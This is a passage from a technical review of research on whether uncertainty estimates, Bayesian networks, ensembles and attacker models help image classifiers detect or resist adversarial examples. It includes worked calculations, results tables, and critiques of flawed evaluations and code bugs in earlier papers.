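Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that an adversarial change must push an image off the surface on which natural images lie, because it changes the network's answer without changing what the image shows. They tested two scores that might detect this. For the uncertainty score, they ran each image 50 times through a network with Monte Carlo dropout and measured how much the class probabilities varied between runs. With two classes, the variance is zero if all the runs agree, and 0.16 for each class if half the runs give "cat" 90% and the other half give it 10%.

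The other score estimates density by comparing the signals in the network's last hidden layer with those that training images of the predicted class produce there. It is low when few of those images produce similar signals. Feinman and colleagues expected the uncertainty score to help where the density score fails, for example when an altered image lies near the data of the wrong class but also near the boundary between classes.

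They attacked images that their networks had classified correctly, then tried to distinguish the attacked images from normal images and from images with random noise of a similar size. A logistic regression on both scores reached an AUROC of 92.6% on the MNIST digits, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on photographs of house numbers. The table shows how often each score moved in the expected direction from its value on the original image.

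| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 | Density fell, CIFAR-10 | AUROC of both scores, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 92.2% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Many steps, stopping when the answer changes | 99.2% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Many steps, continuing past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
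| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 98.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

Most of these figures support the weak form, with one serious exception. When the attack continued after changing the answer, uncertainty rose on only 4.0% of CIFAR-10 images. The attack had probably pushed the images so far past the boundary that nearly all the dropout runs agreed on the wrong class. The detector still did well against this attack, presumably because of the density score, so the AUROC figures are weaker evidence about uncertainty than they seem. They also somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers fitted the logistic regression to examples of the same attacks.

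Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four kinds of approximate Bayesian network on MNIST. Their attack took one gradient step against the averaged prediction of 100 sampled networks. They measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks that disagree with the most common answer. All three measures rose as the attack got stronger. These measures also rose when the Bayesian networks were given images made to attack a separate ordinary network.

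Rawat and colleagues found similar increases for random noise and concluded that the networks treat both kinds of altered image as far from the training data. They reported no AUROC, so it is unclear how many attacks an uncertainty threshold would have caught. One of the four networks was also very confident on some images of pure noise, which are very far from handwritten digits. A single gradient step is also a weak attack, and it does not keep raising confidence in the wrong answer as the continuing attack in the table does.

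### Entropy and disagreement can move in opposite directions

Smith and Gal argued that a detector should use mutual information rather than predictive entropy, because entropy also rises on ambiguous images and would cause false alarms. To test this, they blended pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. Blending the pixels gives two overlaid digits, which look unlike anything in the training data. Blending the digits' compressed codes from an autoencoder gives something closer to a real but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the pixel blends.

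They then fine-tuned a large network to tell cats from dogs and applied dropout to its last layers. The normal inputs were test photographs with and without random noise. The AUROC figures below are for a perturbation budget of 5, presumably on the 0–255 brightness scale.

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 43.9% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
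| Many steps | 32.2% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| Many steps with momentum | 34.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% |

With dropout on, the predictive entropy of an attacked photograph was almost always lower than that of a normal one. This fits the attack's aim of raising one class's probability, which lowers the entropy. Mutual information rose under the stronger attacks, but not enough to detect them reliably. For the one-step attack, detection using mutual information was little better than chance, and it was at chance (49.7%) when Smith and Gal counted only attacks that had changed the answer. Doubling the budget hardly changed these results.

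In Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment, the stronger attacks changed the answer on 90% to 92% of photographs with dropout on and on 74% to 76% with it off. These results suggest that dropout did not make the networks harder to attack, although Smith and Gal write that it did. Accuracy on normal photographs was also lower with dropout on, which may account for some of the difference in attack success.

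Mutual information under dropout doesn't always rise either. Malinin and Gales found that, for a dropout network on CIFAR-10, it was lower on attacked images than on normal ones under both many-step attacks. Their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because they used a different dataset and a different network, with dropout throughout rather than only in the last layers. Whether mutual information rises may depend on where a dropout network's regions of false confidence lie.

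A defender could reject inputs with unusually low entropy, since reversing the test turns an AUROC of 4.8% into 95.2%. Malinin and Gales suggest rejecting inputs whose uncertainty is too far from a typical value in either direction. This would catch an attack that pushes entropy below its normal range, but an attacker could stop as soon as the entropy looked normal. It also abandons the weak form's premise that the network should be more uncertain about an altered input than about a normal one.

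Feinman and colleagues had used variance rather than mutual information, and Smith and Gal suggest why this worked. They expand the logarithm in the formula for mutual information and keep only the first term, replacing ln p with p − 1. This leaves the variance between models, summed over the classes. Smith and Gal didn't report a separate AUROC for variance, but a small calculation with two classes and two equally weighted models shows where the approximation holds.

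| Probability of "cat" in the two models | Sum of variances | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 52% and 48% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 99% and 97% | 0.0002 | 0.0027 |

The approximation is good unless both models are nearly certain, when it is more than ten times too small. It can also rank two inputs in the wrong order. Variance is higher for models at 52% and 48% than for models at 99% and 97%, but mutual information is lower. Attacks tend to push predictions towards certainty, so the two scores may differ most on adversarial inputs.

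### Dirichlet outputs

Dropout and ensembles need many predictions to measure disagreement. A network can instead output a distribution over possible class probabilities in one pass, usually a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution has one positive number α for each class, called its concentration. The predicted probability of a class is its concentration divided by the total of all the concentrations. A larger total means the distribution clusters more tightly around that prediction, so there is less uncertainty about the probabilities. Mutual information then measures the spread of the possible probabilities rather than disagreement between sampled networks. The calculation below uses two classes.

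| α for "cat" and "dog" | Predicted probability of "cat" | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 90 and 10 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.007 bits |

Concentrations of 1 and 1 represent complete ignorance, while 50 and 50 represent certainty that the picture is ambiguous. An ordinary softmax would output 50/50 in both cases.

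Malinin and Gales call a network with such an output a Prior Network, because it outputs a prior distribution over class probabilities. They trained it to produce a large total concentration on familiar images and a concentration of 1 for every class on unfamiliar ones. This requires unfamiliar images to train on, and for a CIFAR-10 classifier they used CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's. They trained a second version to treat one-step adversarial examples as unfamiliar too. Then they attacked both versions, along with an ordinary network and a dropout network, without trying to avoid detection.

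The many-step attacks reached a joint success rate above 90% against the ordinary network and the dropout network, even with small budgets. The rate peaked at about 80% against the standard Prior Network, at a much larger budget of 30. It peaked at 15% against the version trained on one-step adversarial examples. All the networks misclassified between 8.0% and 8.5% of normal images.

The standard Prior Network was still excellent at recognising unfamiliar photographs. Its uncertainty separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 90.8% for the ordinary network and 83.7% for dropout. A network can therefore be good at detecting new kinds of object and still be confident on most successful attacks. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the choice of training data. CIFAR-100 photographs are natural images, so training on them gives the network no information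 about unnatural ones. The improvement from 80% to 15% came from adding adversarial examples, so the Dirichlet output alone is unlikely to explain it.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* uses the same kind of output to correct the drop in CLIP's uncertainty under attack, which occurred on CIFAR-10 with a budget of only 1/255. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog", and gives each description a similarity between −1 and 1. The paper converts each similarity s into a concentration:

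α = e^((s + 1) / 0.07)

Suppose two descriptions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 to one image, and 0.20 and 0.15 to another. The predicted probabilities are 67% and 33% for both images, but the total concentration is about four times as large for the first. The total concentration can therefore indicate whether any description fits the image well.

Earlier methods for making CLIP more robust trained it to move each attacked image towards the correct description. The paper's method also trains on attacked images but aligns the whole Dirichlet distribution. This preserves the total concentration and the image's similarity to related classes, such as "wolf" for a picture of a dog. After this training, uncertainty on CIFAR-10 again increased with the difficulty of the input. The model was also less certain than the original CLIP on normal images. Across 16 single-label datasets and one multi-label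 dataset, the paper reports better calibration under attack, competitive robustness and preserved accuracy on normal images.

This shows that training can correct the direction uncertainty moves. It is weaker evidence that a model with a good representation of uncertainty will detect attacks it wasn't trained on, because the improvement again required adversarial examples in training.

### Testing whether the answer is stable

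Instead of relying on the network's stated confidence, one can check whether its answer stays the same under small, harmless changes to the image. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) use six such changes, which are slight rotation, random noise, blur, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the answer the same and one minus the average shift in confidence. If five of the six changes preserve the answer and confidence shifts by 10 percentage points on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.87.

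On unaltered images, the consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at picking out wrong answers, on average, in every family of models across 201 evaluations. For convolutional networks with fixed weights, its AUROC was 5.7 percentage points lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

The reason is that the logits already contain most of the information. If the top logit exceeds the next by 3, the smallest shift that closes the gap lowers the top logit by 1.5 and raises the other by 1.5. The length of this shift is √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12. In general, a change to the image can alter the answer only if

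gap between the top two logits ≤ √2 × length of the shift in the logits

A small gap therefore makes instability likely, and it also lowers softmax confidence. Consistency can add information beyond softmax confidence only if, among images with the same gap, the logits shift further when the answer is wrong. Kalita and Singh found almost no such tendency on unaltered images, with an AUROC of 51.5%.

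An attack changes this because it manipulates the gap itself. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, softmax confidence separated attacked from normal images with an AUROC of 37%, so attacked images usually received more confidence than normal ones. The consistency score had an AUROC of 83%. Kalita and Singh had predicted this pattern before running the experiment. It plausibly arises because the attack fits its changes closely to one exact image, and a blur or rotation partly disrupts them.

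The consistency score also did better than the logit gap on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where confidence was again misleading, but not on images with other kinds of corruption. Kalita and Singh recommend consistency checks only where there is reason to think confidence itself is corrupted. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but far fewer attacks then changed the answer.

### Attackers who know about the detector

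In most of the experiments so far, the attacker did not try to avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, first against attackers unaware of the detector and then against attackers who knew everything about it. They report that all ten failed against attacks designed for them.

Some detectors failed even against a strong attack by someone who didn't know about them. One had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but it caught only 81% of Carlini and Wagner's, with a false alarm rate of 28%. The density score of Feinman and colleagues didn't work on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals. In Feinman and colleagues' own test, density had fallen on 92.4% of images under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes few pixels. Carlini and Wagner used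 a version that changes many pixels slightly. Whether a score rises or falls can evidently depend on details of the attack.

The dropout detector did better than most. On MNIST, it caught 96% of simple attacks with a false alarm rate below 1%, and 75% of the stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of the stronger attacks. When Carlini and Wagner first tested it against an attacker who knew about the detector, it still caught 60%. They concluded that their attack was badly designed and replaced it, though a less persistent evaluator might have stopped at that result and called the detector fairly robust.

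Several detectors worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. One had worked on MNIST because the border pixels of the digits are almost always exactly zero, and attacks usually change them a little. Rawat and colleagues' results come only from MNIST, so they need particular caution.

Malinin and Gales tested Prior Networks against an attacker who tried to change the answer without changing the uncertainty. With a budget of 40, the attacker obtained the intended wrong answer from an ordinary network almost every time. It succeeded 45% of the time against the standard Prior Network and 40% of the time against the version trained on adversarial examples, and needed many more steps to do so. The AUROC of the Prior Networks fell by only about 10 percentage points.

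These results are encouraging, but the dropout detector had also seemed to hold up in its first such test, and Malinin and Gales acknowledge that their method still needs to be tested against stronger attacks of this kind. They also found that attacks built to evade detection on one network failed on separately trained copies, so an attacker without access to the defended network would have had a much harder time.

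Grosse and colleagues used their Gaussian process classifier to search for the smallest change to an input that would give a wrong answer with over 95% confidence without raising the uncertainty above its original level. The tasks were recognising spam and telling apart two kinds of digit or two kinds of clothing. The search produced wrong answers every time, though confidence often ended just below the target, at about 94.8%.

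For digits, attacks that also had to keep uncertainty low changed the input by almost the same amount as attacks that didn't. The average change was 0.053 with or without this requirement for the digits 1 and 9, and 0.030 with it and 0.029 without it for 3 and 8. If uncertainty were a reliable sign of an attack, keeping it low should have required a noticeably larger change.

They then gave the altered inputs to Bayesian neural networks that had not been used to find them. These networks misclassified many of the inputs, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. For comparison, they also tested inputs from an attack on an ordinary network. These fooled the Bayesian networks less often, and the networks' uncertainty was generally high when they did. This may explain some of the earlier positive results, since attacks that ignore uncertainty tend to leave it high on the inputs that fool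 a Bayesian network. The experiment is small, with two classes at a time and a Gaussian process fitted to only 750 examples. One clothing task also needed much larger changes than the others. Still, the experiment shows that two different kinds of Bayesian model can both be wrongly certain about the same inputs.

### Detection as a form of classification

Better detectors might avoid these failures, but there is reason to doubt that they will be easy to build. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that any detector robust to changes up to a budget ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2. A robust detector here must classify the normal image correctly, so it can't reject everything, and it must reject or correctly classify every altered version within the budget.

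Suppose a detector meets this standard on a photograph of a cat with a budget of 8/255, and an attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the altered photograph. If the detector gives an answer, the classifier repeats it. The answer must be "cat", because the altered photograph is within 8/255 of the original.
2. If the detector rejects the photograph, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of it for one that the detector accepts. There is at least one, because the original is within that distance.
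3. The classifier gives the detector's answer for whichever accepted image it finds. That image is within 4/255 of the altered photograph, which is within 4/255 of the original, so it is at most 8/255 from the original and the answer must again be "cat".

The argument works for any measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. It resembles a result in coding theory that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 gives a detector robust up to ε. If computation time is ignored, the option to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the perturbation size the defender can withstand.

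Running the classifier takes a very large amount of computation. It cannot check every image in the neighbourhood, and when the detector is a deep network, no known method reliably finds an image that the detector accepts. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast, robust classifier does. The theorem implies only that any robust detector can be used to build a slow robust classifier.

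Tramèr thinks this gap is unlikely to make detection a workable defence. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power does. For example, adversarial training can already make a network robust on all of its CIFAR-10 training images, but this robustness doesn't fully carry over to new ones. He also points out that people recognise slightly altered images easily, so some efficient way of doing it must exist. He admits that nobody knows whether extra computation could make up for missing data.

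The theorem provides a quick test of published claims. Tramèr estimated the robust accuracy that the reported results of 14 detectors implied at half the perturbation budget. For 12 of them, it was higher than any classifier had achieved at the time. Feinman and colleagues' detector implied at least 43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 36% for the best robust classifier. Feature squeezing, which like the consistency score checks whether a prediction survives simple changes to the image, implied at least 67% on ImageNet, compared with 54%. Another CIFAR-10 detector implied 75%, compared with 30%.

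These estimates add up false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors, so they tend to understate what each paper claimed. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as if they held for the worst attack. The excess shows that the results could not plausibly hold for the worst attack, though they may be accurate for the attacks tested.

A mathematical proof of robustness rules out this kind of overstatement, and among defences with such a proof, the results for classification and detection matched closely. On CIFAR-10, the best proven classifier in the comparison was right on 39% of images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the best proven detector reached 37% with a budget of 8/255.

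This makes even the weak form of the claim hard to satisfy. If an uncertainty score could detect every attack up to a given size, we could correctly classify images altered by attacks up to half that size by searching nearby images for one with a low score. The theorem does not imply this for a score that only has to detect attacks not designed to evade it.

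## Are Bayesian networks, ensembles and generative classifiers harder to fool?

A detector adds a warning but doesn't change the network's answer. According to the strong form of the claim, a network with better uncertainty estimates will mostly keep giving the right answer under attack. Bayesian networks and ensembles might do this because an attack has to change the average of many predictions. Generative classifiers might also do it, since they learn what the inputs of each class look like, and a change too small to see should hardly affect how well a picture fits its class.

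### How averaging can cancel an attack

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argues that for an idealised Bayesian network this gradient is zero at almost every natural input, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow.

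Like Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, they treat natural inputs as points on a surface, the data manifold. If a network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, the loss cannot change along it, so any slope must be perpendicular to it. The training data do not determine these slopes. For any network whose loss has slope v at some point on the surface, another network gives the same answers on the surface but has slope −v at that point. Both fit the data equally well, so if the prior does not favour either, they have the same posterior probability and their slopes cancel when averaged.

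Suppose an input has two coordinates, and the second is zero for every natural picture. Two networks agree on all natural pictures, and both give one picture of a cat a score of 4, or 98.2% for "cat". When an attacker changes the second coordinate by t, the scores become

network A: 4 + 3t  network B: 4 − 3t

Setting t to −2 fools network A, which now gives "dog" 88%. Network B gives "cat" more than 99.99% at the same point, so the average for "cat" is still 56%. Setting t to +2 fools network B instead, and the average is again 56%. The slopes +3 and −3 cancel, and in this example no value of t brings the average below 50%.

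The theorem assumes unlimited training data, a network large enough to represent the true function, training that reaches zero loss, a smooth data manifold, and predictions averaged over the exact posterior under an uninformative prior. Training can reach zero loss only if no natural input is ambiguous, because a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 always leaves some loss.

The existence of an opposite network does not by itself show that the two networks are equally probable. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) call the cancellation in the earlier paper a conjecture and prove it for a special case in which the network is infinitely wide, its weights have independent normal priors, and the data lie on a flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin.

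An infinitely wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process. Its average prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities between the input and each training example, and for common architectures these similarities depend only on inner products and lengths. Suppose there is a training example at (2, 0) and an input at (1, 0). Moving the input off the line through both points, to (1, 0.1), leaves their inner product at 2 and raises the input's squared length only from 1 to 1.01. This increase is the square of the shift, so its slope at (1, 0) is zero, and so is the slope of the average prediction in that direction.

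This version holds for any amount of data, but if the loss is not zero, there may still be slopes along the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the individual networks usually still have slopes off the surface, so only their average is protected. Images do not lie on a flat subspace, apart from details such as the blank borders of MNIST digits. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect the result to hold approximately, because with many similarity functions only nearby training examples affect a prediction, and a curved surface is nearly flat at close range.

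### Adversarial examples without a gradient

A zero gradient describes the loss at one point and does not show what happens a short distance away. Suppose the scores of the two networks are instead

network A: 4 + 3t − 2t²  network B: 4 − 3t − 2t²

At t = 0 the slopes still cancel, so a one-step attack that starts there doesn't move the input. At t = 3 the scores are −5 and −23, and the averaged prediction is 99.7% for "dog". An attacker can find this error by trying a few values of t. A gradient attack that starts from a small random shift also finds it, because the slopes cancel only on the data manifold and the loss rises in both directions away from the manifold.

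Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks. They also report experiments in which Bayesian networks were substantially more robust than ordinary ones to attacks that use no gradients, but this result does not follow from the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the network has zero loss on every natural input, which rules out errors on the data manifold. Real networks do make such errors, as Gilmer and colleagues found on the concentric spheres.

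### The tests on digits and clothing

To see whether gradients cancel in finite networks, Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on the MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in a network of about 1.8 million weights, and with variational inference in another. The networks correctly classified 89% to 95% of normal test images. On 1,000 test images from each dataset, the gradients of single networks were far from zero, but the average gradients shrank as more sampled networks were included and settled near zero at around 100 samples.

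They then attacked 500 images with a perturbation budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Network | Random changes | One gradient step | 15 gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
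| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Carbone and colleagues take this as evidence that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective. It is also evidence that the attacks missed errors. On MNIST with HMC, random changes produced wrong answers on 15% of the images, but the 15-step attack did so on only 3%. At least 12% of the images could therefore be misclassified within the budget by changes that the stronger attack missed. An attack should do at least as well as random changes, so these figures reflect the weakness of the attack as much as the robustness of the network.

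In a larger experiment with more than 1,000 architectures, the more accurate HMC networks were more robust, whereas the most accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust. Networks trained with variational inference did not clearly become more robust as accuracy rose, and on Fashion-MNIST they seemed to become less robust. All these comparisons used the one-step attack.

### What stronger attacks found

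Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness. In the code for Carbone and colleagues' experiments, they found three faults that each weakened the attack. They do not dispute the theorem.

The code applied softmax twice. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 100% for the right digit into 23%. If the network instead gives a wrong digit 100%, the right digit's probability rises from 0% to 8.5%. The loss that the attack is meant to increase can therefore vary only between 1.46 and 2.46.

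Some logits were also so large that the gradients became exactly zero. If one logit exceeds the other by 200, the probability of the losing class is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit number format can't represent a number that small, so the computer stores it as zero, and the slope of the loss becomes zero too. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, which reduces a gap of 200 to 2 and restores a slope of about 0.12. They then tested the altered images on the original network. In this case, the network's extreme confidence had prevented the attack from exposing its vulnerability.

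The third fault was that the attack raised the average of the networks' losses instead of the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose one of ten networks is already wrong and gives the correct class a probability of 1%. Lowering that to 0.0001% raises the average loss by 0.92 but lowers the correct class's averaged probability by just 0.1 percentage points. Lowering another network's probability from 99% to 50% raises the average loss by 0.07 but lowers the averaged probability by 4.9 points. Much of an attack on the average loss is therefore directed at networks it has already fooled.

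After correcting these faults, Feng and colleagues attacked the MNIST networks again.

| MNIST network | One step, reported | One step, corrected | Many steps, reported | Many steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Some of the drop may come from larger changes to the images, because the original experiment used a budget of 0.1 and the appendix of Feng and colleagues gives 0.3 for the corrected attack. This problem doesn't arise with another paper, where two of the same faults in the code gave an HMC network an accuracy of 40% on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

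They also trained their own networks with four methods of approximate Bayesian inference: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference over the weights, and a newer variational method over the functions that the network can compute. Each step of the attack averaged over 10 sampled networks, and the final predictions averaged over 100. Before the attacks, accuracy was above 99% on MNIST, 92% to 93% on Fashion-MNIST and 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy under attack for small convolutional networks on the first two datasets and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

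| Method | MNIST, budget 0.3, 40 steps | Fashion-MNIST, budget 0.1, 40 steps | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255, one step | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Variational, weights | 0.6% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational, functions | 0.6% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

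Every network did worse than random guessing against the 40-step attack, and the Bayesian networks had no real advantage over the ordinary one. The Fashion-MNIST column uses the same budget as Carbone and colleagues, whose HMC network had seemed to classify 82.6% of the images correctly under the 15-step attack. On CIFAR-10, variational inference over functions appeared to add 20 percentage points of robustness under the weaker single-step attack, but its advantage shrank to less than one point with 40 steps.

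These results are strong evidence against the strong form of the claim for networks of this size. HMC approximates the posterior more accurately than any other available method, but its classification accuracy under attack was about the same as that of cruder approximations. If vulnerability came mainly from a poor approximation, HMC would probably have done noticeably better. A defender of the claim can still reply that HMC is an approximation and that the theorem concerns an infinite limit. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether a much larger one would be more robust.

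The same paper tested whether the Bayesian networks could detect the attacks, which first changed the answer and then lowered the uncertainty. The test used an even mix of normal and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. Perfect detection would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and rejecting all the normal images first 12.5%. HMC scored 60% on MNIST and 41% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 18% to 29% for the other methods. On CIFAR-10, the three methods that could be run all scored about 20%. Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing, which fits most of these figures. On MNIST, however, HMC's more accurate posterior still detected attacks better than random rejection, though it did not protect the answer.

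They also found faults in Smith and Gal's code, which had produced some of the better evidence for detection with mutual information. The code clipped the pixel values of the noisy photographs among the normal inputs, which ranged from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 1. The photographs therefore all looked nearly the same, and their epistemic uncertainty was very low. The code also left the batch normalisation layers in training mode, which let statistics about each batch of images leak into the predictions, and it applied softmax twice. After the corrections, rejecting the most uncertain photographs was no better than rejecting at random, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. The AUROC of about 73% that Smith and Gal reported for many-step attacks should therefore carry little weight.

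### Ensembles with shared weaknesses

We can also use the cancellation argument to work out when an ordinary ensemble should help. Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of several linear classifiers like the earlier one, with 3,072 pixel values and an average weight of 0.05, and each gives a photograph a score of +2 for "cat". Each weight has a part that all the classifiers share and a random part that differs between them. Averaging mostly cancels the random parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. If the weights are normally distributed, the smallest change per pixel that brings the average score to zero is as follows, in units of 1/255.

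| Share of weight variance in common | 1 classifier | 5 classifiers | 100 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 7.4 | 33 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the classifiers have nothing in common, a hundred of them can withstand a change ten times as large as a single classifier can. If they share half of the variance, even an infinite ensemble can withstand a change only 41% larger. The theorem of Carbone and colleagues describes the first case, because its assumptions make the slopes off the data manifold cancel completely. This cancellation isn't guaranteed in an ensemble of networks trained from different starting weights, because they all learn from the same data and often learn the same features.

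The twelve-network ensemble of Goodfellow and colleagues seems to have had such shared weaknesses. Its error rate was only about three percentage points lower when the attack targeted one network instead of all twelve, so the other eleven gave almost no protection.

Carbone and colleagues expect the bootstrap to be ineffective for a related reason. Resampling the training data changes which points on the data manifold each network learns from, so the networks differ along the manifold rather than in the directions that lead off it. This agrees with Bekasov and Murray's earlier finding that bootstrap models gave the same wrong answers as each other.

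### Modelling the attacker

The Bayesian networks discussed so far treat their weights as uncertain but assume that the input has not been altered. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) adds uncertainty about the input. It models the attacker as a random process that turns an original input x into an altered input x′ with probability p(x′ | x, θ), where θ is the network's weights. The dependence on θ allows for an attacker who knows the network.

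Their first defence runs when the network receives an input. It treats the original input as unknown and considers many candidates for it. It then weights the network's prediction for each candidate by the probability that the attacker would have turned that candidate into the input received. The simplest version uses training images as the candidates.

Suppose there are two candidates, a cat at distance 2 from the altered picture and a dog at distance 3, and we model the attacker as random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The weights are proportional to e^(−2²/2) = 0.135 and e^(−3²/2) = 0.011, or 92% and 8% after scaling. The network classifies only the candidates, not the altered picture. If it gives "cat" 99% on the first and 2% on the second, the final prediction is about 92% for "cat".

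A variant also updates the probabilities of the sampled networks, giving more influence to those that best explain the altered input. Arce and colleagues show that randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an input, is a special case of the first defence.

Their second defence works during training. It replaces the probability of each label with its average over the attacks that the model of the attacker might produce:

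p(label | x, θ) = average of p(label | x′, θ) over x′ drawn from p(x′ | x, θ)

Conventional adversarial training is the limiting case in which the attacker always chooses the worst change and training keeps only one set of weights. Arce and colleagues use several models of the attacker. One adds random noise to one-step attacks, another mixes plain noise with one-step attacks that have different objectives, and a third is a neural network that learns to attack while the classifier learns to resist.

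They tested these defences on a small Bayesian network for MNIST, trained with variational inference. The adversarial change to each image could have a Euclidean length of at most 2, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.07.

| Network | Accuracy, normal digits | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network without a defence | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
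| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Weighted candidates | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Weighted candidates, updated networks | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The undefended network had a posterior over its weights, but its accuracy still fell to 6%, in line with the results of Feng and colleagues. The explicit model of the attacker raised the accuracy. In the training defences, the network was trained on attacked images, so the improvement is not a side effect of better uncertainty about ordinary data.

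The comparison with conventional adversarial training is weaker than it looks, because that baseline also used only one-step attacks, while stronger versions train on attacks with many steps. Its accuracy on normal digits was 87%, compared with 96% for the undefended network, which also suggests it was a poor example of the method. The noise did seem to help. Against a 50-step attack, the version that added noise to the same kind of training attack still classified 67% of the digits correctly, compared with 14% for the baseline.

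The two defences that weight candidates have the highest accuracy under the 50-step attack. These figures are evidence of robustness only if the attack was adaptive, meaning that it took the weighting into account instead of targeting the underlying network alone. The defences are also slow. Arce and colleagues used 5 sampled networks and 100 randomly chosen training images, and classifying one digit took about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.6 milliseconds. A sample of 100 images has only about ten of each digit, which may explain part of the lost accuracy on normal digits.

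These two defences also gave very poor uncertainty estimates. Their average loss on normal digits was 10.2 with equally weighted networks and 3.5 with updated ones. A classifier that gave every digit a 10% probability would have a loss of 2.3, so both must have been extremely confident in some of their errors. The mixture of attacks had a loss of 0.22 on normal digits and 2.9 under the 50-step attack. The defences that best preserved the answers had some of the worst probabilities, so it is hard to attribute their robustness to good uncertainty estimates.

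The framework also applies to predicting quantities. On a dataset of wine quality scores, the many-step attack raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2 points. The error rose from 0.74 to 1.09 for the network defended using the mixture of attacks, and from 0.79 to 0.90 for the one defended using the learned attacker. These results come from small datasets and small networks, so they do not show that the approach would work on photographs.

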